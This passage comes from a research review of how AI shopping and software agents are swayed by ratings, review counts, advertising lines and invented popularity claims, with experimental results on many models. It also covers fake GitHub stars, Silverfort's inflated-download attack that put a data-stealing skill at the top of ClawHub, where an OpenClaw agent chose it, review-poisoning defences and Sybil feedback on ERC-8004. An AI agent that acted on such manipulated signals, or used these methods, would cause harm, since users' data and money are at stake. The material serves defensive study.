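| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 (n.s.) | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 32 | 62 | 30 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 | 53 | 31 | 62 |
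| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 (n.s.) | 9 (n.s.) | 13 | 1 (n.s.) | −6 (n.s.) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 (n.s.) | −1 (n.s.) | 1 (n.s.) | 1 (n.s.) | 0 (n.s.) |
| People | 5 (n.s.) | 9 (n.s.) | – | 10 | – |

When it had to pick one of two products, o4 Mini chose the higher-rated one about 91% of the time, a gap of 81 points over the lower-rated one. The gap was roughly 30 to 80 points for 14 of the 17 models. People chose the higher-rated product only about 52% or 53% of the time.

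The human estimate is imprecise because even a 9-point effect of price was not significant in that sample, so the true effect of ratings on people may be somewhat larger than 5 points. But other evidence also suggests that the effect is modest. Cherep and colleagues cite a field experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair in which an extra half star raised sales by about 5%. In the British experiment with headphones and vacuum cleaners, inflated stars raised the worst product's share of choices by about 6 points.

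Many of the models seem to choose by rating first, then by price, and an advertising line affects them most when the products match on both. For example, price moved Llama 4 Maverick's choices by 30 points when ratings differed and by 93 when they were equal. The advertising line moved GPT-5's choices by 13 points in the original trials and by 53 when ratings and prices were both equal. Claude Sonnet 4 fits this pattern less well, because the advertising line moved its choices by 37 points even when ratings differed.

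Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano barely responded to ratings, and the reason was position bias rather than scepticism. GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product it saw first about 94% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards the one it saw second. Reviews, whether fake or honest, would have little effect on either model.

### Turning ratings off with one sentence

In the main trials, the agent had no information about the user's tastes. Cherep and colleagues also ran six of the models with a one-line description of the user, such as "The user values highly-rated products" or "The user doesn't put much stock in what other customers think."

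The models chose mainly by whichever criterion these sentences favoured and gave the others little weight, even when that meant accepting a worse price or rating. When the description played down ratings, price mattered more. Describing how much the user trusted expert recommendations had a similar effect on the advertising lines. The lines lost nearly all of their influence if the user distrusted experts, and the models followed them almost every time if the user valued experts highly.

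This suggests that agents use ratings as a default guess at what the user wants, and drop the guess when the user says otherwise, rather than taking ratings as the truth about quality. However, the sentence describes a preference and contains no warning that the ratings might be false, so it can't show whether the models would discount a score they had reason to suspect.

### What a tenth of a star is worth

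A well-calibrated agent would give more weight to a wide ratings gap than a narrow one, since a wide gap is usually better evidence. Cherep and colleagues tested this with a further set of pairs that covered a range of gaps. An extra rating point rarely produced a significant preference, except in Claude Sonnet 4, and even doubling the price had only a modest effect. They concluded that the response is nearly binary, with a small lead enough to trigger it and a larger lead adding little. The ratings finding is open to doubt because the paper selects its pairs on a 100-point scale. If the "point" in this test is a point on that scale, a graded response would also produce a small effect.

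Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found a more graded response in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (This Allouah is not the co-author of *Robust Sparse Voting*.) They built a mock shop that showed an agent eight products in two rows of four, with all their prices, ratings and review counts on the same page. The agent had to buy one for a user who had stated no requirements. For each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels.

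They then fitted a model in which every product has a utility U, made up of contributions from each of these features, and the chance that the agent picks product j is

exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8))

For GPT-4.1, one star adds 8.3 to U, so a tenth of a star multiplies the odds of selection by exp(0.83), or about 2.3. That raises a product's chance of being picked from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 20% (odds of 2.3 to 9). The next table gives the chances for other changes. Its figures for review counts are calculated from the fitted model.

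| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Faking a tenth of a star can be cheap. The product in the previous section, with 40 ratings and a mean of 3.8, needs four fake five-star ratings to reach 3.9. At $19.40 each, they would cost about $78. If all the product's customers used GPT-4.1 under these conditions, its share of sales could double from 10% to 20%. A product with 274 reviews and a mean of 4.2 would need 40 fake five-star ratings, at about $776, to gain a tenth of a star.

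Agents also responded to review counts, which the people Gandhi and colleagues tested almost ignored when judging which products had bought reviews. This makes agents harder to fool with a few ratings, but it gives sellers a second reason to buy reviews in bulk, since each one raises the count as well as the average.

Agents in the same mock shop did not always follow ratings. In one test, Allouah and colleagues made the products identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. An agent that treated ratings as ground truth would choose that product every time. GPT-4o failed to choose it in 72% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 29% and GPT-4.1 in about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Larger rating differences substantially reduced these errors, as would be expected if the agents' preference for a product grew with its rating advantage.

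Position explains some of the misses. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a place in the top row was worth about as much as halving the price, and telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. The effects of position and the "Overall Pick" badge persisted when the agent received a plain text list of products, which is closer to a merchant's product feed, instead of a picture of the page.

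### When following a weak signal is sensible

How often an agent picks the higher-rated product doesn't show how much it trusts ratings. If two products cost the same and nothing else separates them, the best policy is to pick the higher-rated one every time, however weak the evidence is. An agent that picks the higher-rated product nine times out of ten therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake, even though that product wins expert tests only about 57% of the time.

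How much extra an agent will pay for a higher-rated product shows how much weight it gives to ratings. Suppose the better of two power banks is worth $20 more to the user than the worse one. If the higher-rated one is better 57% of the time, choosing it over the other gains the user (0.57 − 0.43) × $20 = $2.80 on average, so the agent should pay at most $2.80 extra for it.

By this standard, the agents in the mock shop overpaid. Allouah and colleagues estimated that a seller with a rating 0.1 stars higher could raise its price without losing sales by about a quarter when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third when it was Claude Sonnet 4, and 67% when it was GPT-4.1. Even the smallest of these premiums, $6.25 on a $25 product, would be justified only if the better product were worth about $45 more than the worse one ($6.25/0.14). GPT-4.1's premium would require a difference of about $120.

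These calculations are rough. The 57% figure comes from comparing ratings with laboratory tests, and a user may also value what other customers enjoyed. The price increases come from the fitted model, not from a direct test of increases that large. On the other hand, the 57% covers rating gaps of every size, and a gap of a tenth of a star probably means less than the average gap. The calculations also assume that a user who gets a bad product loses only the difference in value. The loss can be far greater if an agent installs the top-ranked add-on and it is malicious.

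### Pricing an unverified claim

A star average at least comes from a system that counts ratings. A seller can write "best-selling model" in its own product description without selling anything. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such a sentence is worth in money:

1. They take two products with matching prices, ratings, numbers of ratings and specifications, and add one sentence to the description of one of them.
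2. They ask a model many times which product it would recommend, switching which product has the sentence and which appears first.
3. They raise the price of the product with the sentence in steps, up to 26% above the other.
4. They find the premium at which the model recommends that product only half the time.

The sentence's price-equivalent is the smallest premium g for which S(g) ≤ ½, where S(g) is the share of recommendations that the product gets when it costs a fraction g more than its rival. The full audit consisted of 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products.

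At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended headphones described as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials. But it also recommended headphones with an added neutral sentence almost every time, so the choice rate alone can't distinguish a persuasive claim from filler. The two differed in the price test, where the neutral sentence was worth 2% of the price and the best-seller claim was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. Six kinds of sentence that GPT-4o favoured in at least 95% of equal-price trials were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price.

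Popularity claims had to be large to matter. "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% and "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" 1.3%. A claim to be the number one model with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%, the highest figure in the range. These differences reward honest sellers for real popularity, but a dishonest seller can inflate the customer count at no cost.

The value of the 10,000-customer claim varied widely between models, from 13.4% for Llama-3.3-70B and 10.4% for GPT-4o mini to only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet. Claude Sonnet's low figure seems to be partly due to its sensitivity to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept recommending the supposed best-seller at more than twice the price, but it was mostly ignoring prices. When two products were identical and one cost 10% more, it picked the more expensive one 44% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues caution that the percentages are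 approximate, because the values for the strongest claims moved by up to about 8 points when they reworded the question.

They also point out that an agent influenced by such claims isn't necessarily irrational. If 10,000 people really did choose the headphones, an agent that ignored this would be wasting some evidence about them. The experiment assumed that the claims were true. The models' responses also depended somewhat on relevance. For GPT-4o, a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine.

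GPT-4o would pay a 22.3% premium for a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it." This is an error, because the two descriptions give the same information. Llama-3.3-70B had no preference between them, so not all models make this error.

### Claims against stated requirements

An agent makes a clearer mistake when a popularity claim leads it to ignore what the user asked for. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built shopping tasks with about five options each. Only one option met every requirement in the request, and the others each missed exactly one, such as the preferred brand. They then added a line to one of the inferior options saying that it had sold more than 10,000 units in the last month.

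| Model | Correct choices without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.5% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 55.5% |

The claim therefore led the models to disregard a stated requirement in a substantial minority of tasks, and the newest of the four models lost the most accuracy. Training a small model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't prevent this. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 66.5%, while that of a comparable model without the training fell from 82.5% to 66.5%.

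The effect depended on how close the options were in quality. In a similar test on job applications, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between candidates judged on three criteria. When the wrong candidates missed only one criterion, an invented recommendation for one of them cut accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When they missed two, accuracy stayed at about 99%. In the shopping tasks, GPT-4o discounted the sales claim more when warned about bias. An instruction to guard against bias and prioritise quality reduced the loss from the claim from 19.5 points to 8.5.

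### Models that resisted invented credentials

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger resistance in some models. In its simulated market, agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with agents acting for the businesses, and paid for an order. Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. One version invented credentials, such as a Michelin guide listing and a James Beard award nomination. Another invented popularity, with "50,000+ satisfied customers", a number one ranking and a made-up quote from a happy diner.

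Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained fairly stable. GPT-4o was more vulnerable, and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent clearly more payments to businesses with invented credentials or popularity.

Better models may not be better at recognizing false claims. GPT-4.1 was one of the models that ABxLab's advertising lines influenced most, by 57 points when ratings and prices were equal. The task probably explains much of the difference from the simulated market, where each customer's agent had to find a list of dishes and amenities at the lowest price. A Michelin listing didn't help with that goal, so an agent could resist the claim without doubting it. In ABxLab, the agent had to decide which product was better with no stated preferences to guide it, so an endorsement was relevant.

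Another possible reason is that the agents hardly compared offers. In a separate test by Bansal and colleagues, models accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer is unlikely to be fooled by a rival's false credentials, but also unlikely to choose an honest rival's better price.

In these experiments, popularity claims influenced the agent most when it had no other clear basis for choosing. This gives some protection to users with precise requirements, but much less to someone who asks for "a good pair of headphones". Sellers of near-identical products have the most reason to invent such claims.

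### Repeated praise in the reviews

In the review experiments by Hou and colleagues, generic false praise alone moved up the product that a model had ranked last. A stronger attack added invented claims about specific product features. When every review contained such a claim, the product rose 40 places with GPT-5.5 and 44 with Qwen3.5, in categories that averaged about 52 products.

Their defence limits how much repetition can achieve:

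1. A model goes through the reviews and extracts claims that connect a concrete feature with an observation, such as "the battery lasts two days". It discards general praise and emotion.
2. It merges claims that mean the same thing, even when the wording differs.
3. It records whether each claim occurs at all, without counting how often. Positive and negative claims about the same feature stay separate.
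4. The model that ranks the products reads this summary in place of the reviews.

With this defence, generic praise in every review moved the last-ranked product up by only two places. When the researchers left out the merging and kept only the extraction, it rose 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. Against invented feature claims, the defence stopped the attack from growing with volume but didn't stop it altogether:

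| Places gained by the last-ranked product | Claims in 20% of reviews | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no defence | 13 | 28 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5, cautionary prompt | 12 | 25 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5, merged claims | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5, no defence | 18 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5, cautionary prompt | 16 | 24 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5, merged claims | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Hou and colleagues say that the method doesn't check whether a claim is true. A false claim of two-day battery life appears in the summary just as a true one would. A seller who knows about the defence would do better to spread many different false claims across its reviews than to repeat one.

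Merging also discards honest evidence. Ten independent reports that a charger overheats are much stronger evidence than one, but after merging they count the same. That makes sense if an attacker could have written all ten, but it wastes evidence if they came from ten separate buyers. In the researchers' own tests without an attack, losing the counts did no visible harm. With the defence alone, the share of relevant products in GPT-5.5's top ten on Taobao rose slightly, from 56.0% to 57.1%, as judged by another language model.

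### Newer models, fake deals and fake shops

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models were not consistently more or less sceptical than older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted invented credentials, but a sales claim reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and GPT-5.5 still promoted products because of repeated praise. In ABxLab, GPT-5 responded more strongly to ratings than GPT-4o and less strongly to advertising lines. In *Research* (Harvard Business Review), Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional methods on four models and found that only ratings consistently influenced the models much as they influence people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects. If newer models learn to ignore slogans but keep relying on ratings, sellers will have more reason to falsify ratings.

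Tests from November 2026 show that agents still differ widely in how they handle suspicious offers. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips by nine models. They bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, but Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The test used a deal rather than a rating, so it doesn't directly measure how much agents trust ratings.

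Fake shops are a harder test of whether an agent questions its source, because a scammer who controls the site also controls any ratings on it. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports that scammers now use AI to copy real online stores and that agents often can't tell the copies from the originals. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. Risky sites, including knock-off sellers and sites impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

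When a risky site did appear, chatbots recommended it as a place to shop in 57% of cases, mentioned it without comment in 34%, and warned the user in only 9%. ChatGPT warned users most often, in 24% of cases. Smaller brands were the most likely to lose their place to a scam site, perhaps because there is less independent information about them.

These results are closer to everyday use than most of the research. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most studies of AI shopping advice send researchers' own queries directly to a model, bypassing the products that consumers use. Those products may add search results, safety filters or shopping data that change the answer. Podqi tested the consumer chatbots themselves but asked only for advice, so its figures don't show how often an agent with a payment card would have completed the purchase.

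## Attacks on the registries where agents find software and services

A registry is a public directory where agents or their users find software, skills or other agents. Many registries let anyone publish, and they rank entries by a popularity count or an aggregate score. The agent may run whatever it picks, and if the software is malicious, it can copy the passwords stored on the user's computer.

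### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or to show approval, but about a dozen websites also sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched all of GitHub for bought ones. (This He is not the author of the Amazon studies.) Their tool, StarScout, went through 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 and looked for two patterns:

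- An account stars a single project and does nothing else on GitHub, apart from at most one other action on the same project that day.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars at least ten of the same projects in step, so that each project gets 25 or more stars from the group within 30 days.

The second pattern arises because merchants promise quick delivery and reuse their accounts. Together the two patterns matched about 6 million stars. Some had gone to well-known projects that probably hadn't bought any, since fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only projects where suspected stars made up more than 10% of the total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and outnumbered the other stars. That left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.8 million stars.

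A single star doesn't reveal whether someone paid for it, so He and colleagues couldn't directly measure how many of StarScout's flags were right. Instead, they checked which projects had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90% of the flagged projects had gone, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. If ordinary projects flagged by mistake disappear at the same 5% rate, then at least 90% of the flagged projects were not ordinary. The evidence for accounts is weaker. About 57% of the flagged accounts had gone, compared with 3.5% normally, so the same reasoning shows only that at least 55% were not ordinary. Projects can also disappear for reasons other than bought stars, such as pirated content. StarScout also missed some fakes, finding 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that was already known.

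Suspected fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in any month, but they were concentrated in a small number of projects. In July 2024, about one in six of the projects that gained 50 or more stars had a fake-star campaign. Anyone looking for newly popular software that month would have come across projects with fake stars far more than 1% of the time.

Many of these projects seem to have spread malware. The names of the deleted ones mostly advertised pirated software, game cheats and cryptocurrency bots, which are common baits. He and colleagues couldn't inspect the deleted code, but they inferred from the names and from similar projects still online that most of it was malicious. They could inspect the surviving projects, and in a random sample of 299, 31% were spam or phishing. One malicious project had 111 stars, at least 109 of them probably fake. It looked like a blockchain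 application, but it stole the user's cryptocurrency when run. The team reported 130 phishing projects to GitHub, and all were gone by August 2025.

Fake stars did little for a project's later popularity. A 1% rise in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, then by slightly fewer than expected. A 1% rise in genuine stars was followed by 0.36% more the next month. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect careless developers who both buy stars and neglect their projects. Few people seem to have built on the software. Projects with fake-star campaigns had published 738 packages in software registries, and 70% of these had no other package depending on them.

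This offers little protection against malware, because 84% of the projects were active for less than ten days and a short burst of attention may be all the attacker needs. He and colleagues suggest that genuine interest faded because the projects showed little other activity. A person browsing a project's page can notice that nobody reports bugs or contributes code, but an agent can't if it sees only a search result with a star count.

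### A planted skill at the top of ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers and extend with skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a task such as managing a calendar. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. In March 2026, skills with more downloads appeared higher in ClawHub's search results.

Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how researchers at that security company moved a skill of their own to the top. ClawHub's normal download route had sensible checks. It limited how many requests an address could send, and it counted no more than one download of a skill per hour from the same address or user. But the developers had accidentally left open a second route to the counter that had no checks at all, so anyone who found it could raise any skill's count without limit. The researchers used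 it as follows:

1. They published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. It looked like an ordinary utility, but whenever it ran it also sent the user's name and network domain to a server that the researchers controlled. They disguised this as routine usage reporting, and nobody identified the skill as malicious.
2. They sent requests for more than 20,000 false downloads. Within minutes the skill ranked first in its category.
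3. Over the next six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies.

A real attacker could have taken passwords or files instead of names. The 3,900 runs don't represent 3,900 people, since someone whose agent used the skill ten times a day would account for 60 of them. Silverfort also didn't compare the skill with an identical one that had an honest download count, so the test doesn't show how many runs the false downloads caused.

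In a separate test, the researchers asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub and received each skill's name, a summary and a score based on the skill's downloads and how well it matched the request. The agent picked the planted skill and gave the high score as its reason.

This suggests that a false count can steer an agent, but it is a single demonstration. Models don't always explain their choices accurately, and the agent might have chosen the planted skill for its description alone. A stronger test would repeat the request many times with the count at zero. The shopping experiments varied ratings in this way, and most models changed their choices, so the agent's explanation is plausible. Silverfort did not report how many of the 3,900 runs involved a skill that an agent had chosen on its own.

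Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours. The fix closed the open route, so ClawHub now relies on its normal checks, which only slow an attacker down and depend on addresses being hard to get. At one counted download an hour, a single address would need more than two years to add 20,000 downloads, but a thousand addresses could add them in 20 hours if they stayed within the other limits.

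Silverfort recommends its own plugin, ClawNet, which has the agent's model review a skill's code before installation and can block it. The plugin is part of the agent's software, so the review runs automatically. Silverfort gives no figures for how many malicious skills ClawNet catches, and any reviewer would struggle to detect data theft that looks like usage reporting.

### Whether popular skills are safer

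A genuine download count is some evidence of safety, because ten thousand users are more likely than ten to notice a theft and report it, and the registry can then remove the skill. An apparent victim had posted such a warning on the page of the GitHub project that stole cryptocurrency. But this protection requires real users and time, and none of the 20,000 downloads that took the Outlook skill to first place came from real users.

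The GitHub data allow a rough comparison between stars, which are easy to fake, and a place on GitHub's Trending page, which is harder to fake. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects with fake-star campaigns appeared on the Trending lists that He and colleagues checked. Of those 78, 21% were spam or phishing, compared with 31% in the random sample of other surviving projects. A place on Trending may therefore indicate a lower risk, although chance could explain a gap of this size in samples this small. A one-in-five risk would still be far too high for an agent that installs software unprompted. All of these projects had suspected fake stars, so the figures don't measure the risk in popular software generally.

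A few attackers who inflate their download counts can make popular skills riskier than average. Suppose a hypothetical registry has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, and 99 of the honest ones have enough downloads to make the list of top skills. If no malicious skill makes the list, choosing from it is safe. If ten attackers inflate their counts enough to join it, 10 of the 109 skills on the list are malicious, or about 9%, compared with 1% of the whole registry. An agent would then be safer picking a skill from the registry at random. So even if popular skills have been safe in the past, that record is a poor guide once downloads become easy to fake. A malicious skill at the top of the list also reaches more people than one at the bottom.

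### How ERC-8004 works

Agents can also hire other agents, and the ERC-8004 standard is meant to help them choose. Its registries run on a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, designed it for agents from different organisations that have no earlier dealings with one another. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It has three parts:

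- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it. The token can link to a file that describes the agent and says how to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number, optional labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to evidence such as proof of payment.
- The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator could put down a deposit and redo the job. This part was not yet live on any of the three chains in May 2026.

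Owners can sell their tokens, and the feedback stays attached to the agent's ID number, so a dishonest operator can buy a good record without having earned it.

The original draft of ERC-8004 let clients leave feedback only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted the task. A later draft from Ethereum kept that rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The live version dropped both restrictions. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation*, which follows the January 2026 text, requires no authorisation and accepts negative numbers and decimals, so that feedback can also record values such as a trading loss or a response time.

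The old authorisation rule, since dropped, made it hard for strangers to slander an agent, but it also let a bad agent choose who could review it. It did little to prevent self-promotion, because an owner could authorise any number of their own accounts. Ethereum's draft acknowledged that Sybil attacks remained possible under it.

The designers think the registry should make feedback public and let readers decide whom to believe. The function that averages an agent's feedback requires the reader to list which reviewers to include. The designers expected others to build services that rate the reviewers. RNWY reports that Crapis, head of AI at the Ethereum Foundation, also argued for independent monitoring services on a podcast in February 2026.

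There is a good argument for this design, because readers have different needs and a formula fixed in the registry would be hard to change. But an agent that knows none of the reviewers has no list to supply. If it lists everyone, it gets the unfiltered average that the designers warned against. According to Xiong and colleagues, services that would rate reviewers didn't yet exist.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

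Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the three chains up to 13 May 2026. Most of the 173,473 registered agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed a service. The team then set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can trust it:

1. The numbers behind it measure the same thing on the same scale.
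2. A few false records can't move it far.
3. Each record reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
4. Changing it costs more than the change brings in.

The registry met none of these conditions. Even under the single label "review", some reviewers on Ethereum scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. Other records contained revenue in dollars or response times. If one client gives an agent 5 out of 5, another gives it 100 out of 100, and a third records that it earned $560, the agent's unfiltered average is about 222. If clients record response times, slower agents get higher numbers.

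The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one record of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Capping values at 100 would stop this attack but not ordinary ballot-stuffing. Most agents have very few ratings, so by the formula used earlier for false fives, the median agent needs only one more rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. For example, an agent with a single rating of 80 gets there with one false 100. Depending on the chain, 68% to 88% of agents need at most five such ratings.

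More than 98% of the records on each chain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Some of these reviewers may still have been real clients who used a free service or skipped an optional field. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment used by x402, a payment standard for agents. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This check misses clients who used free services or paid in other ways. But about 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to any description at the end of the study, so it is hard to see what service most of those agents' reviewers could have used.

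Leaving one record cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of a record there. This comparison shows that an attack is cheap, but not that it is profitable, because the $0.70 is what the agent had already earned, not what a better score would add. Most agents had no traceable income, so there has been little to steal so far. The risk would grow if agents started buying expensive services based on these scores, because the registry doesn't limit how much a buyer can lose by trusting a score, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

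| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with no payment or task evidence | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
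| Rated agents that keep any feedback without them | 84.2% | 22.1% | 13.2% |

### How far to trust the Sybil flags

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the owner's address, so an owner can put a little money into a new account, or wallet, and post a rating from there. To find such wallets, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same source, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains.

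This method can flag innocent people. Ten strangers who fund new wallets by withdrawing money from the same cryptocurrency exchange will share a source if the exchange pays them all from one account. Xiong and colleagues excluded sources that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't describe excluding exchanges. A company that sets up wallets for its customers would cause the same error.

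The method also misses attackers who fund each wallet from a different place, and excluding smart contracts creates another gap. One operator on Base used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets were never active again. The main flag seems to miss this group, although it is one of the clearest cases in the data.

The behaviour of the largest flagged groups makes an innocent explanation unlikely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common source wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, about three-quarters of all feedback on that chain. About 73% of those records gave a score of exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine wallets wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

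Coordination doesn't prove dishonesty, though, and 70 is an odd score to give an agent you want to promote. When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged records from agents that also had unflagged feedback, the median agent's average score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base. Some of the groups may be automated services that test many agents and post the results from several wallets. Their scores could be accurate, but a reader should count each group as one source, like the hotel chain with 200 purchasing agents.

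The evidence for deliberate promotion is strongest on Ethereum, where flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid description and listed a service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Someone trying to win customers would concentrate on these usable agents, because customers can hire them. Removing the flagged records lowered the median score by 16 points among the usable agents that also had other feedback.

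Without the flagged feedback, 1,312 agents on Ethereum, 954 on BNB Smart Chain and 3,770 on Base would still have at least one feedback record. Together they make up about 3.5% of all registered agents. The number with genuine feedback is higher if many of the flags are wrong, and lower if many Sybil wallets were not flagged.

For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero (0.05), a result that doesn't depend on the flags. If scores measured quality, agents that did well on one chain should tend to do well on the other. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare, so this is only modest evidence against the scores.

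### Proposed repairs and later figures

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to ERC-8004:

1. Define one test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
2. Give each label a unit and a permitted range, and reserve one label for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with the more robust rule discussed earlier, including a cap on each reviewer. One reviewer had left 1,181 records about a single agent.
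4. Require every record to refer to a payment or task, or at least count supported and unsupported records separately.
5. Make feedback more expensive as its influence grows, for example with a deposit that the reviewer loses after a successful dispute.
6. Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, limit each group's influence, and extend the ban on self-review to wallets that share a source with the owner's.

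The first two mostly require agreeing on definitions. Some projects have already adopted parts of the second and third. Nuwa's version of the registry limits values to between 0 and 100, and a service called Helixa ignores the plain average and calculates its own score for agents on Base. These measures protect only the people who use those projects.

The fourth change works only if somebody checks the evidence. Reviewers can now write anything in the payment field. On Base, 92.6% of the records that claimed a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence. Checking is also hard. Xiong and colleagues followed 669 payment references on Base, and 668 led to a single escrow account, which holds the client's money and later pays the provider at another address. The payment itself therefore doesn't show which agent the client hired.

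The sixth change would have the same weaknesses as the flags. Honest customers of one exchange could end up sharing a single limit, and an attacker who knew the rule could get around it by funding wallets from several exchanges.

Later figures suggest that most agents still have too little feedback for any formula to help. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David examined Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026 and found that about 95% of registered agents had no reviewer. Registered agents rarely reviewed one another. Most feedback came from ordinary wallets, although agents may control some of those too. More active agents tended to have better reputations, but OB-David thought this was probably because they had more chances to receive feedback. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that agents may deal with and assess one another without recording it on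 the blockchain.

ASPERN, a company that sells data on agents, reported in early December 2026 that ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 agent ratings it had read (*Where anyone was rated*). Of the 236,855 agents with any rating, 92% had exactly one rater.

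## What changes when many agents rely on the same score

AI agents could make the weaknesses of ratings worse by following scores more closely than people do, or by copying one another's choices and making the same mistakes. If they trusted ratings exactly as much as people do, they would face the same weaknesses without adding to them.

### What a false score earns

An attacker's profit from false ratings is

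profit = buyers × change in choice probability × margin per sale − number of false ratings × cost of each

The product described earlier needed 56 false ratings of 5 to raise its mean rating from 3.8 to 4.5. For illustration, suppose each false rating costs $10, 1,000 buyers consider the product, and the seller earns $5 per sale. The attack costs $560.

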